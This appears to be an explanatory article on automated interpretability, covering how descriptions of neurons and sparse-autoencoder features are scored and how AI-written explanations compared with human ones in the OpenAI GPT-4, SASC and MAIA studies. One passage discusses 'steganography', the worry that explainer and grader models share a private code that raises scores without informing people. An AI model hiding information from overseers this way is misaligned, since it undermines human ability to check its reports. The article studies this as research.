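# Automated versus human-written explanations of neural network components

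## How descriptions of neurons are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses one AI system to describe, in ordinary language, what the internal parts of another respond to or do. People traditionally wrote such descriptions by hand, after looking through the inputs that activated a given part. Since 2023, several research teams have compared the two kinds of description, and some have reported that the AI-written ones were at least as good as the human-written ones. Judging those reports requires knowing how descriptions are written and graded, since both steps involve choices that can favour one kind over the other.

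### Neurons, features and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into long lists of numbers that it recomputes layer by layer. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens them to neural activity in the brain. A neuron is one unit inside the network, and it produces one number per token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, locate neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer. If $x$ is the list of numbers arriving there for a token, and $w_j$ is the list of weights that neuron $j$ learned in training, the neuron's activation is

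$$a_j = f(x \cdot w_j)$$

where $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The neuron fires on that token when $a_j$ is positive. Image models have neurons too, and those respond to pictures or regions of pictures.

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several kinds of input with no obvious connection. Feldhus and Kopf put this down to superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. The popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, an encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $h$, and a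 decoder rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$h = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}h + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. Each entry is a feature and, like a neuron, has one activation per token. Some SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) have 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at once.

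OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, announced in May 2023, gives a safety reason for describing neurons in words. A model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, so researchers would like to look inside. Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text from SAE features with descriptions, so that a person can check what the detector relies on. One feature, described as "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", appeared in 11 peer reviews written by people and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. An auditor who knows this can decide whether a formatting quirk is fair grounds for suspicion.

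GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model that OpenAI's project examined, has 307,200 neurons, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features. These are too many for people to describe by hand. Paulo and colleagues estimate that machine-written descriptions cost about $200 per million features.

### Writing a description

The usual procedure goes back to the research paper by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) behind OpenAI's announcement of the same title. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and record a neuron's activation on every token. They then pick the exemplars, the inputs shown to the writer of the description, which are usually those on which the neuron activates most. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts and kept the top 20 for each neuron, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

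The exemplars then go to the explainer, the model or person that writes the description. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and gave it forty excerpts of 32 tokens each. They put the active tokens between double angle brackets and listed the tokens' activation strengths after each excerpt. In one case the excerpts included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer wrote a sentence about words for directional movement, often a return or reversal. The last step is to test the description on other text.

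The choice of exemplars affects how well a description fits. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest exemplars, they got concise descriptions that fitted strong activations but failed on weak ones. Exemplars from the whole range of strengths gave better coverage, but sometimes led to descriptions too broad to mean much. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, insist that the test text should not overlap with the exemplars. But Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the software library released by Paulo and colleagues took 10 of each feature's 50 test examples from the set it had given the explainer.

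*DECODE* (2026) points out that SAE features have no ground-truth description and that different explainers often contradict each other about the same feature. For one GPT-2 Small neuron on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues neurons and features, GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5 wrote of mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Without a correct description to compare against, researchers have to test each description by how well someone who knows only that description can predict when the neuron will activate.

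### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and generation

The oldest of the four common scores for language models is the simulation score of Bills and colleagues. A simulator, usually another language model, receives the description and a text and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the real activations $a_t$, over all tokens of all test texts together:

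$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A bar marks an average. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the actual activations score 0. In an invented example, a neuron activates on names of flowers and weakly on words for smell, and the test text has five tokens.

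| | The | garden | rose | bush | smells | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "names of flowers" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "words about gardens" | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0.64 |

For the precise description, the numerator is 54 and the denominator is $\sqrt{48 \times 64.8} \approx 55.8$. For the vague one, they are 34 and $\sqrt{48 \times 58.8} \approx 53.1$. Missing the weak activation on "smells" lowers the score much less than the two false alarms do. But the false alarms could only occur because the text contained "garden" and "bush". On "She picked a rose yesterday", both descriptions would lead to the same predictions and get the same score.

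Simulation rewards getting the right tokens in roughly the right proportions. One weakness is that the score also depends on the simulator. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at pattern-matching, and a poor simulator can presumably sink a good description. The expense is another problem, since the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. Researchers therefore test on few texts and often use a "top-and-random" set, in which some texts are the neuron's strongest and the others come at random. Chen showed how much such a set gives away. In OpenAI's published files the five strongest texts come first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else, with no description at all, scores 0.227 on average over 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, made with the descriptions, score 0.160. (GPT-4 did not have the order of the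 texts, so this is no sign of cheating.)

Detection asks for less. A model receives the description and a whole text and answers yes or no: does this text activate the feature? In fuzzing, the text comes with some tokens marked, and the model has to tell correct markings from wrong ones. Researchers usually report both as balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates:

$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of true cases accepted} + \text{share of false cases rejected}\right)$$

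Guessing scores 0.5 on both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced the two tests, found them at least five times cheaper than simulation. A description can score well on detection if it identifies the right kind of text, even if it is wrong about which word matters, and can score well on fuzzing if it names the right word but leaves out the context. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted sample texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, which is decent support for all three.

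In fuzzing, the position of the marks can also give away the answer. In the tests stored on Neuronpedia, activation peaks on the exact middle token in 91% of the activating examples. Chen's rule of answering yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the actual scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and did not find that such cues change how features rank, so the result is more a reason to distrust the absolute level of a score than the rankings.

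Generation turns the test around. A model writes new texts to fit the description, and researchers run them through the network:

$$\text{generation score} = \frac{\text{generated texts that activate the feature}}{\text{all generated texts}}$$

A variant of generation scoring in Atkinson and Feucht's notes takes the average activation on texts generated from the description, subtracts the average on unrelated text, and divides by the standard deviation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes earlier work that applies the same idea to neurons, SAE features and vision models. Descriptions score well when all the texts that fit them activate the feature. The method misses anything else that activates the feature, because it only generates texts that fit the description.

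### Why a description that is too broad can score well

Two standard quantities make these gaps easier to compare. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the description covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs that really activate the neuron:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{active and covered}}{\text{active}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{active and covered}}{\text{covered}}$$

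Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on pets.

| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall alone cannot distinguish the description "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision alone cannot distinguish it from the narrower "cat". Asking people whether a description fits the neuron's strongest exemplars has long been a common check, but it measures only recall.

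The OpenAI team credits Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), of which Gao was first author, describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and reports that an explanation covering every "stop" still scores highly. Random test text contains few other uses of "stop", so the explanation's false positives rarely appear.

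Balanced accuracy has the same problem when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description covers those 10 and 10 others. Half of what the description covers is wrong, but its balanced accuracy over the whole collection is still 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this failure in real networks by adding false labels at random until a correct label covered twice as many inputs. Ordinary correlation fell noticeably for 99.9% of neurons, but correlation on top-and-random sets did so for only 60%, and balanced accuracy for 54%. Generation-based tests instead tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow.

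Newer methods can still produce descriptions that are too broad. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts with deliberately broad descriptions and has a second agent revise them against real activations to make them more precise. Dugan and colleagues informally checked their own 2026 pipeline and found that about half the descriptions were essentially perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

### What a contest between people and machines has to fix

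All of this applies equally to human writers and machines. Comparing the two requires five more choices, each of which can affect the result.

- Who the humans are. Bills and colleagues paid contractors to write their human baseline. Other candidates are a researcher who has studied the network for months, or the authors of the paper.
- What evidence each side sees. The exemplars may be all there is. Or a writer may also get activation statistics, a list of the words that the feature makes more likely, or the chance to try out new inputs.
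- How many attempts each side gets. Under best-of-k, an explainer writes k descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. If a person and a machine were equally good, with scores that vary at random from draft to draft, the best of 20 machine drafts would beat the person's single draft 20 times in 21.
- Who judges. It can be a formula, a model or a panel of people. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, cautions that people who write descriptions are not always aiming for high fuzzing and detection scores, and that descriptions people find good may need a different score.
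- On which inputs. A description drawn from the strongest exemplars looks better on strong activations than over the whole range.

A machine-written explanation may score higher than a human-written one because it captures something about the network that the person missed, or because a simulator can use it more easily. A label can score well without showing what a neuron does. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. "Full stops" would score well in both cases, and only tests that interfere with the neuron could distinguish them. Each of the comparisons since 2023 therefore raises the question of whether a higher score reflects better understanding or better labelling.

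## The first comparisons in 2023: contractors beat GPT-4, and GPT-3 beat published labels

Two research teams independently compared machine-written descriptions with human-written ones in 2023 and got opposite results. At OpenAI, paid contractors wrote better descriptions of neurons than GPT-4 did. In a study done mainly at Microsoft Research, descriptions by the older and weaker GPT-3 scored higher than labels that other researchers had published two years before. In both studies most descriptions scored badly, whether people or models wrote them, so the margins are hard to interpret.

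### GPT-4 as writer and grader

OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, which Bills and colleagues published on 9 May 2023, used GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator. As the explainer, GPT-4 worked from human-written examples. Its prompt showed several other neurons, each with text excerpts and a researcher's description, such as "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community". The excerpts for the new neuron came after these examples.

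*大语言模型的解释*, a partial Chinese translation of the paper, describes the prompt's format. Each line held one token and its activation, which the researchers had rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. Negative activations became 0, and the largest activation observed for that neuron became 10. When fewer than a fifth of the tokens in an excerpt were active, the prompt listed the active ones again at the end to help GPT-4 focus on them.

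*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused OpenAI's data, reports that the excerpts were 64 tokens long and that GPT-4 received the five on which the neuron activated most. Showing GPT-4 more excerpts hardly changed the scores, and showing it weaker activations lowered them.

As simulator, GPT-4 predicted a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. The researchers did not simply take its most likely answer. They took the probability $p(k)$ that GPT-4 gave to each number $k$ and computed the expected value:

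$$\hat{a} = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p(k)$$

If GPT-4 gave equal probability to 0 and 8, the prediction was 4. A vague description therefore tends to produce middling predictions on many tokens, which correlate poorly with the activations of a neuron that is inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) later built on this scheme in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, using models they had fine-tuned for the task.

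### The contractors' lead

OpenAI concluded that "even GPT-4 gives worse explanations than humans", and inferred that there was room for improvement. The gap was small, with an average simulation score of 0.15 for GPT-4's descriptions and 0.18 for people's, according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of course slides from National Taiwan University.

Both numbers are very low. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in a neuron's activations that the predictions account for, so a description scoring 0.15 accounts for about 2% and one scoring 0.18 for about 3%. Chen's rule, which used no description at all, scored higher than either on a sample of these neurons. About 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, had a GPT-4 description that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI found most of those neurons not very interesting. (Even these deserve caution: *Rigorously Assessing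 Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) re-tested 300 of the top-scoring descriptions and judged them risky to rely on.)

The contractors almost certainly described only a sample of the neurons, so some of the 0.03 gap could be luck. They were also not specialists in GPT-2. Two members of the team, Nick Cammarata and William Saunders, had set up early baselines with descriptions by researchers, but the contractors supplied the human baseline that OpenAI lists among its main experiments. Someone who had spent months studying the network might have beaten the contractors' average of 0.18.

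Two examples suggest that people noticed relations to the preceding text that GPT-4 missed. For one neuron, GPT-4 wrote "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", which scored 0.14. The human answer on the Taiwanese slides is that the neuron activates just after a misspelled word. For another, GPT-4 wrote "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions", while the human answer was that the neuron activates when a pattern is broken, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. In both cases, the active tokens have little in common except their relation to the text before them. GPT-4 seems to have sorted the active tokens into categories and listed the categories.

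These two neurons were picked as examples, and at least one of the human answers probably came from a researcher, since OpenAI's list of contributions credits Steven Bills with finding the "pattern break" neuron. They therefore illustrate a type of mistake but don't show how often the contractors avoided it. According to Pichat and colleagues, the more general fault was that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad.

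GPT-4 could fix some of this when given more evidence. In one example on the slides, it first described a neuron as detecting "all", based on the strongest exemplars. Given sentences containing "all" on which the neuron did not activate, it changed its description to "not all". OpenAI made this into a procedure in which GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them, which raised scores. Larger explainers also scored higher on average than smaller ones. So part of GPT-4's shortfall came from how the researchers used it and from the limits of a 2023 model.

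A larger part probably came from the neurons. OpenAI acknowledged that many might be polysemantic or represent something people have no word for, and no writer can describe such a neuron well. Another of the team's experiments supports this. The researchers looked for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easy to describe. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated. In layer 10 of the network, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht.

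High scores are expected when researchers can adjust the thing being described until it fits its description. Still, the result shows that GPT-4 could write and simulate good descriptions when there was something simple to describe. If most neurons have no simple description, even an excellent writer would not score far above 0.15, and the contractors' 0.18 may reflect how little room there was to do better more than it reflects their skill.

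In a TechCrunch interview that Mobiinside reprinted in Korean, Jeff Wu, who helped lead the project, said that the use of GPT-4 was incidental and that the tool, if anything, showed GPT-4's weaknesses in this area.

### Whether the score agreed with people, and with the network

When GPT-4 grades its own descriptions, the explainer and the simulator might share habits of phrasing or, in the extreme case, a private code. A description could then help GPT-4 predict activations but give a person little information. Atkinson and Feucht call this worry "steganography", and it also appears in the Taiwanese slides.

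OpenAI therefore asked people to judge descriptions directly. According to the Chinese translation, labelers saw the same top-activating and random excerpts as the simulator, with the activations highlighted in colour. They rated and ranked five descriptions by how well they captured the pattern. GPT-4's descriptions of a neuron were often too alike to rank usefully, so the researchers varied the prompt's examples or prompted GPT-4 for a numbered list of alternatives. Labelers generally preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

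That is decent evidence against a private code. But the five candidates all came from the explainer model, so the result doesn't show whether the simulator treats human-written and machine-written descriptions equally. GPT-4 might simulate neurons more accurately from its own phrasing than from a contractor's. If so, the contractors won even though the grading favoured GPT-4. That possibility makes their small lead a little more believable.

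The researchers also compared the score with the network's behaviour. In ablation scoring, they replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2's predictions of the next token moved. Write $m(x)$ for the model's normal predictions on text $x$, $m(x, s)$ for its predictions with the simulated activations, and $m(x, \mu)$ for its predictions when the neuron is stuck at its average value. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

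$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(m(x, s), m(x))\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(m(x, \mu), m(x))\right]}$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the tokens of the text. A score of 1 means that the model behaves exactly as it did with the real neuron. A score of 0 means that the simulation preserves the model's behaviour no better than a constant would.

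Ablation scores rose with simulation scores on average and required much more computation, so OpenAI used the simulation score for nearly everything else. However, descriptions with a simulation score of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only about 0.6 on top-and-random texts and 0.3 on random ones, according to the Chinese translation. On random texts, a description could therefore predict a neuron's activations almost perfectly and still miss most of the neuron's effect on GPT-2's output. The remaining errors barely lower the correlation, but they evidently fall where the network is sensitive to them.

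### GPT-3 against labels from 2021

*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called SASC, for "summarize and score". It applies to any function $f$ that takes text and returns a number, such as a neuron or a model that predicts activity in one small region of a person's brain from the words they hear.

SASC first runs a large number of three-word phrases through $f$ and finds the 50 with the highest values. GPT-3 sees 30 of these, picked at random, and has to name their common theme. It does so five times, which gives five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten phrases that are similar to the concept described, called $\text{Text}^+$, and ten that are not, called $\text{Text}^-$. The score is the variant of generation scoring that compares related with unrelated text:

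$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)\right]}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of $f$ over the original collection of phrases. If $f$ averages 5 on the related phrases and 2 on the unrelated ones, and its standard deviation is 3, the description scores 1. A negative score means $f$ averaged lower on the related phrases than on the unrelated ones. SASC keeps the candidate description with the highest score.

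Singh and colleagues compared SASC's explanations with human ones on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. Yun and colleagues had published a dictionary of 1,500 "transformer factors" for BERT in 2021 and had labelled some of them by hand. These factors are features in the sense used for sparse autoencoders, and Atkinson and Feucht call that work a precursor of Anthropic's. Singh and colleagues scored 31 of the hand-written labels in the same way as SASC's.

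SASC's description scored higher in 61% of cases and the human label in 39%. The mean scores were 1.6 for SASC and 1.0 for the human labels. Singh and colleagues concluded only that SASC's descriptions "can be of similar quality" to human ones without the manual work. Individual pairs, such as these seven, are more informative than the averages.

| Human label | Human score | SASC's description | SASC's score |
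|---|---|---|---|
| Institution with abbreviation | −0.42 | publishing, media, or awards | 0.14 |
| Topic: music production | −0.52 | geography | 0.21 |
| Unit exchange with parentheses | −0.11 | names of places, people, or things | −0.10 |
| left. Verb. leaving, exiting | 5.30 | leaving or being left | 0.91 |
| plants. Noun. vegetation | 6.26 | trees | 5.04 |
| park. Noun. a common first and last name | −0.03 | names of parks | 1.87 |
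| Consecutive of noun (Enumerating) | −0.83 | different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology | 9.83 |

### Where SASC's wins came from

A win rate of 61% on 31 labels is 19 wins to 12. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time (a two-sided sign test), so the result is compatible with no difference. The evidence is even weaker than this test suggests, because the 31 cases aren't independent. They come from 25 factors, some of which appear at two or three layers of BERT. The factor for the word "left" appears three times.

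The difference between the means comes from two cases. One is the list of nouns in the last row of the table. The other is a factor whose human label gives the noun "mind" and a dictionary-style definition. SASC's description of that factor, "concept of thinking, remembering, and having memories", scored 11.19, while the human label scored 0.77. Without these two cases, the means are about 1.0 for SASC and 1.1 for the human labels.

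SASC's whole lead comes from factors where neither description met the researchers' own standard. Singh and colleagues consider a description less likely to be correct if it scores below one standard deviation, and they left such descriptions out of a later analysis of topics. Only 11 of SASC's 31 descriptions and 9 of the human labels reach that level. On the 15 factors where at least one of the two does, the human labels won 8 to 7. On the other 16, SASC won 12 to 4. In one of those wins, SASC's "Names of places, people, or things" scored −0.10 and the human label, "unit exchange with parentheses", scored −0.11.

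SASC had another advantage because it had chosen its entry from five candidates using the same score that decided the comparison. Each human label was a single attempt, which Yun and colleagues wrote before this score existed. If all six descriptions of a factor had been equally good, one of SASC's five would have scored highest by chance in about 26 of the 31 cases. The real advantage was surely smaller, because five answers from the same model to nearly the same question tend to resemble each other. But 19 wins is hardly impressive given that advantage.

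GPT-3 may also have misinterpreted some of the human labels during scoring. It had to write phrases "similar to the concept of" each label, which makes good sense for "plants" but much less sense for "repetitive structure detector", "past tense" or "attributive clauses". Given "repetitive structure detector", it could easily write about detectors. The human labels that describe grammar or layout mostly scored around zero or below, while those that name a word or a subject scored far higher, such as "plants" (6.26) and "light" (6.25).

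The most curious case is the factor that, according to its human label, "consecutive of noun (enumerating)", responds to nouns in a row. SASC's description is about culture, but it contains a list of five nouns. When GPT-3 had to write phrases similar to that description, it may well have written more such lists, which would activate a factor for lists. For the human label, it may have written about grammar instead. This is a conjecture, but it would explain both scores. If it is right, the human label was correct even though it scored more than ten standard deviations below SASC's description.

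Wording can also favor human-written labels. The human label "Left. Verb. leaving, exiting" scored 5.30, while SASC's "leaving or being left" scored 0.91, though the two mean almost the same thing. The human one begins with "left", which perhaps made GPT-3 more likely to use the word in the phrases it wrote. Such a large gap between near-synonyms suggests that the comparison measured both how well a label describes the factor and how well it works as an instruction to GPT-3.

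### Modules with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of a BERT factor. To test SASC where they did know the answer, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules. Each one had a secret keyphrase $k$, such as "sarcasm" or "physics", and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With $e$ for the embedding, the module's value on a text $t$ was

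$$f(t) = -\lVert e(t) - e(k) \rVert_2$$

which is highest for texts close in meaning to the keyphrase. SASC had to work out the keyphrase from the module's responses, and the researchers checked by hand whether its description meant essentially the same thing. They also ran a version without the scoring step, in which GPT-3 summarised the top phrases and no score selected among the results.

| Setting | SASC | Without the scoring step |
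|---|---|---|
| Phrases from the module's own dataset | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a dataset picked at random | 67% | 54% |
| Heavy noise added to the module's responses | 68% | 46% |

The right-hand column shows that choosing among candidates by score raised the descriptions' accuracy by 13 to 22 percentage points. SASC's five attempts therefore produced better descriptions, not just higher scores by chance. This matters for the comparison with the human labels, because people who had written five labels and tested each one would presumably have improved theirs too.

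SASC scored 88% under favourable conditions. The phrases came from a dataset about the subject it had to identify, and Atkinson and Feucht suspect that using this collection of datasets inflated the results even when the dataset was random. Each module was also built to respond to phrases close in meaning to a single subject, which are the kind that SASC's prompt for "similar" phrases produces. A factor that responds to closing brackets is a different kind of target. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC misses patterns that need a long context or depend on a word's position in the text, since it uses only short phrases.

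The test mostly measured whether SASC named the right topic. For example, one module came from texts supporting Hillary Clinton and another from texts opposing her, and both had the keyphrase "Hillary". SASC's errors were often near misses, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", though for "ungrammatical" it gave only "language". No people tried to describe these modules, so the 88% can't be compared with a human score.

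Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the BERT factors that SASC had described. For the 25 factors with the most weight in each classifier, they judged by hand whether the description was relevant to the task. They found that 96% of descriptions were relevant for sorting news stories by subject (one was "professional sports teams"), 44% for telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and 35% for recognising the emotion in a tweet. In one of the emotion classifiers, the factor with the largest weight had the description "types of road interchanges". The description may be wrong, or the classifier may have relied on a chance pattern in its training tweets, and SASC's score can't show which.

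## Vision neurons in 2024: an agent and human experts with the same tools

In the 2023 comparisons, the people describing neurons could not run experiments on them. Researchers would normally want to test a hunch about a neuron, for instance by changing one detail of an input and checking whether the activation changes. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave an AI agent, MAIA, and human experts the same software for running such tests. MAIA experimented on neurons in image models, and the experts experimented on some of the same neurons.

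The team, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the two sets of descriptions comparable. That is fair for the artificial neurons, whose correct descriptions were known. On real neurons, the experts did better in two of the three networks on the main test, and in all three when people used the descriptions to pick out photographs.

### How MAIA investigates a neuron

MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, together with a library of Python functions and a long prompt. GPT-4V writes a short program, the researchers' software runs it, and GPT-4V receives the resulting images and activations before writing the next program. The library offers five main kinds of help:

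- A search tool finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most in part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and highlights the regions responsible.
- Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, draws new pictures from prompts that MAIA writes.
- InstructPix2Pix, an image editor, changes a picture according to a written instruction.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which does not know MAIA's current hypotheses, describes images or summarises what they have in common.
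- A log keeps results for later experiments.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one investigation. MAIA started with the exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. It hypothesized that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. Photographs of people in ties can't easily separate these possibilities because faces, chins and ties tend to appear together.

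MAIA therefore generated and edited pictures to test each hypothesis separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose. The face was already there, so the tie was the likely cause. MAIA can also keep the object and vary the setting, as when it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

MAIA is instructed to continue until several experiments support a hypothesis, and then to write a description and a short label. The description should be specific ("dogs running on the grass" instead of "dog") and join unrelated concepts with "OR". For this neuron, the edit supports a description about ties, whereas a writer with only the exemplars might reasonably have chosen formal dress or necks.

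### Eight researchers with MAIA's prompt

Shaham and colleagues recruited eight interpretability researchers who all knew Python. The researchers received MAIA's prompt, wrote programs with the same functions, and answered in the same format. MAIA described 100 neurons in each of three networks, and the researchers described 25 of each 100. They also described a quarter of 85 artificial neurons, for a total of about 96 neurons, or 12 per person if they split the work equally. They took a median of 7 rounds of interaction per neuron, and as many as 39 for the harder ones.

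This comparison is much fairer than those of 2023. The experts knew the field, could collect the same evidence as MAIA and knew what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Each side gave one description per neuron, so MAIA, unlike SASC, could not choose among five scored candidates.

The shared tools may have suited the agent better than the experts, since the researchers designed the library for a language model. An expert working freely might have looked through hundreds of photographs instead of 15, or traced which later parts of the network used the neuron's output. Only one expert described each neuron, so the data don't measure how much two experts would have differed.

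### Scoring descriptions with generated images

ResNet-152 learned to classify photographs, CLIP's image encoder learned to match pictures with text, and DINO learned from images without labels. The team drew neurons at random from early, middle and late layers of each network.

The main machine baseline was MILAN, a captioning model introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) and trained on human descriptions of neurons. It takes the image regions that activate a neuron most and generates a description in one pass, without running experiments.

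The test is a more elaborate form of generation scoring. For each neuron, it has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron, and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", it might write "A Venetian mask" and "A red bus".
2. The prompts from MAIA's, MILAN's and the expert's descriptions go into one pool of 42.
3. Another instance of GPT-4 takes each description in turn and selects the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
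4. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, draws the selected pictures, and the researchers measure the neuron's activation on them.

If $S^+$ is the set of pictures that fit description $d$ best, $S^-$ the set that fit it least, and $a(x)$ the neuron's activation on picture $x$, the description gets two scores:

$$A^+(d) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{x \in S^+} a(x), \qquad A^-(d) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{x \in S^-} a(x)$$

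A good description has a high $A^+$ and a low $A^-$.

Pooling the prompts reduces generation scoring's bias towards narrow descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but a description mentions only trains. If another writer noticed the dogs, the pool also contains prompts about dogs, and GPT-4 may select these as the worst matches for "trains". The neuron then activates on pictures that, according to the description, should not activate it, and $A^-$ rises.

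If all three writers missed the dogs, the pooled prompts would not reveal the omission. Shaham and colleagues accept that the method mainly distinguishes between the descriptions and depends on someone supplying relevant prompts. Pooling can also help a weak description, since GPT-4 may match a vague label such as "animals" with more specific prompts that it wrote for another description. The gaps between writers are therefore probably smaller than they would be with separate prompts.

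### The experts' lead on real neurons

The table gives the published averages, with $A^+$ before the slash and $A^-$ after it. Activations have no common scale across networks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 1.97 / −0.23 |

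MAIA beat MILAN on $A^+$ in every network. Against the experts, it lost on ResNet, won narrowly on CLIP and apparently tied on DINO.

The tie on DINO looks like an arithmetic mistake. The paper also gives results for each layer, and averaging these, weighted by the number of neurons, closely reproduces almost all of the other averages. For DINO, the same calculation gives the experts an $A^+$ of 2.75 instead of the reported 1.97, and an $A^-$ of −0.55, compared with −0.22 for MAIA. If the layer results are correct, the experts won clearly on DINO too.

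The experts' lead there depends on few neurons. Most of it comes from layer 9, where the experts averaged 8.64 and MAIA 6.31. The experts labeled a quarter of the neurons overall, so they probably labeled only about six of the 25 in that layer. MAIA's averages also seem to cover all 100 neurons in each network, while the experts' cover only 25, so some of the difference could come from which neurons the experts were given.

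A few neurons with large activations can dominate such averages, so the researchers repeated the calculation for ResNet and CLIP after dividing each neuron's activations by its 95th percentile. They describe the trends as unchanged, but the experts' lead on ResNet and MAIA's lead on CLIP both grew. On ResNet, the experts scored 2.34 and MAIA 1.63. On CLIP, MAIA scored 1.90, MILAN 1.53 and the experts 1.40.

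The experts scored lower than MAIA on CLIP overall because of its early layers. In the first two of its four stages, they averaged 1.65 and 2.22, compared with MAIA's 2.10 and 2.78. In the last two, they were slightly ahead. In the second stage, the neurons activated more on the pictures that fitted the experts' descriptions least (2.81) than on those that fitted best (2.22), the reverse of what the descriptions predicted. Early neurons often respond to edges or textures, so an accurate description such as "diagonal edges" could fail this test because DALL-E 3 can't draw those features in isolation.

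### When people did the judging

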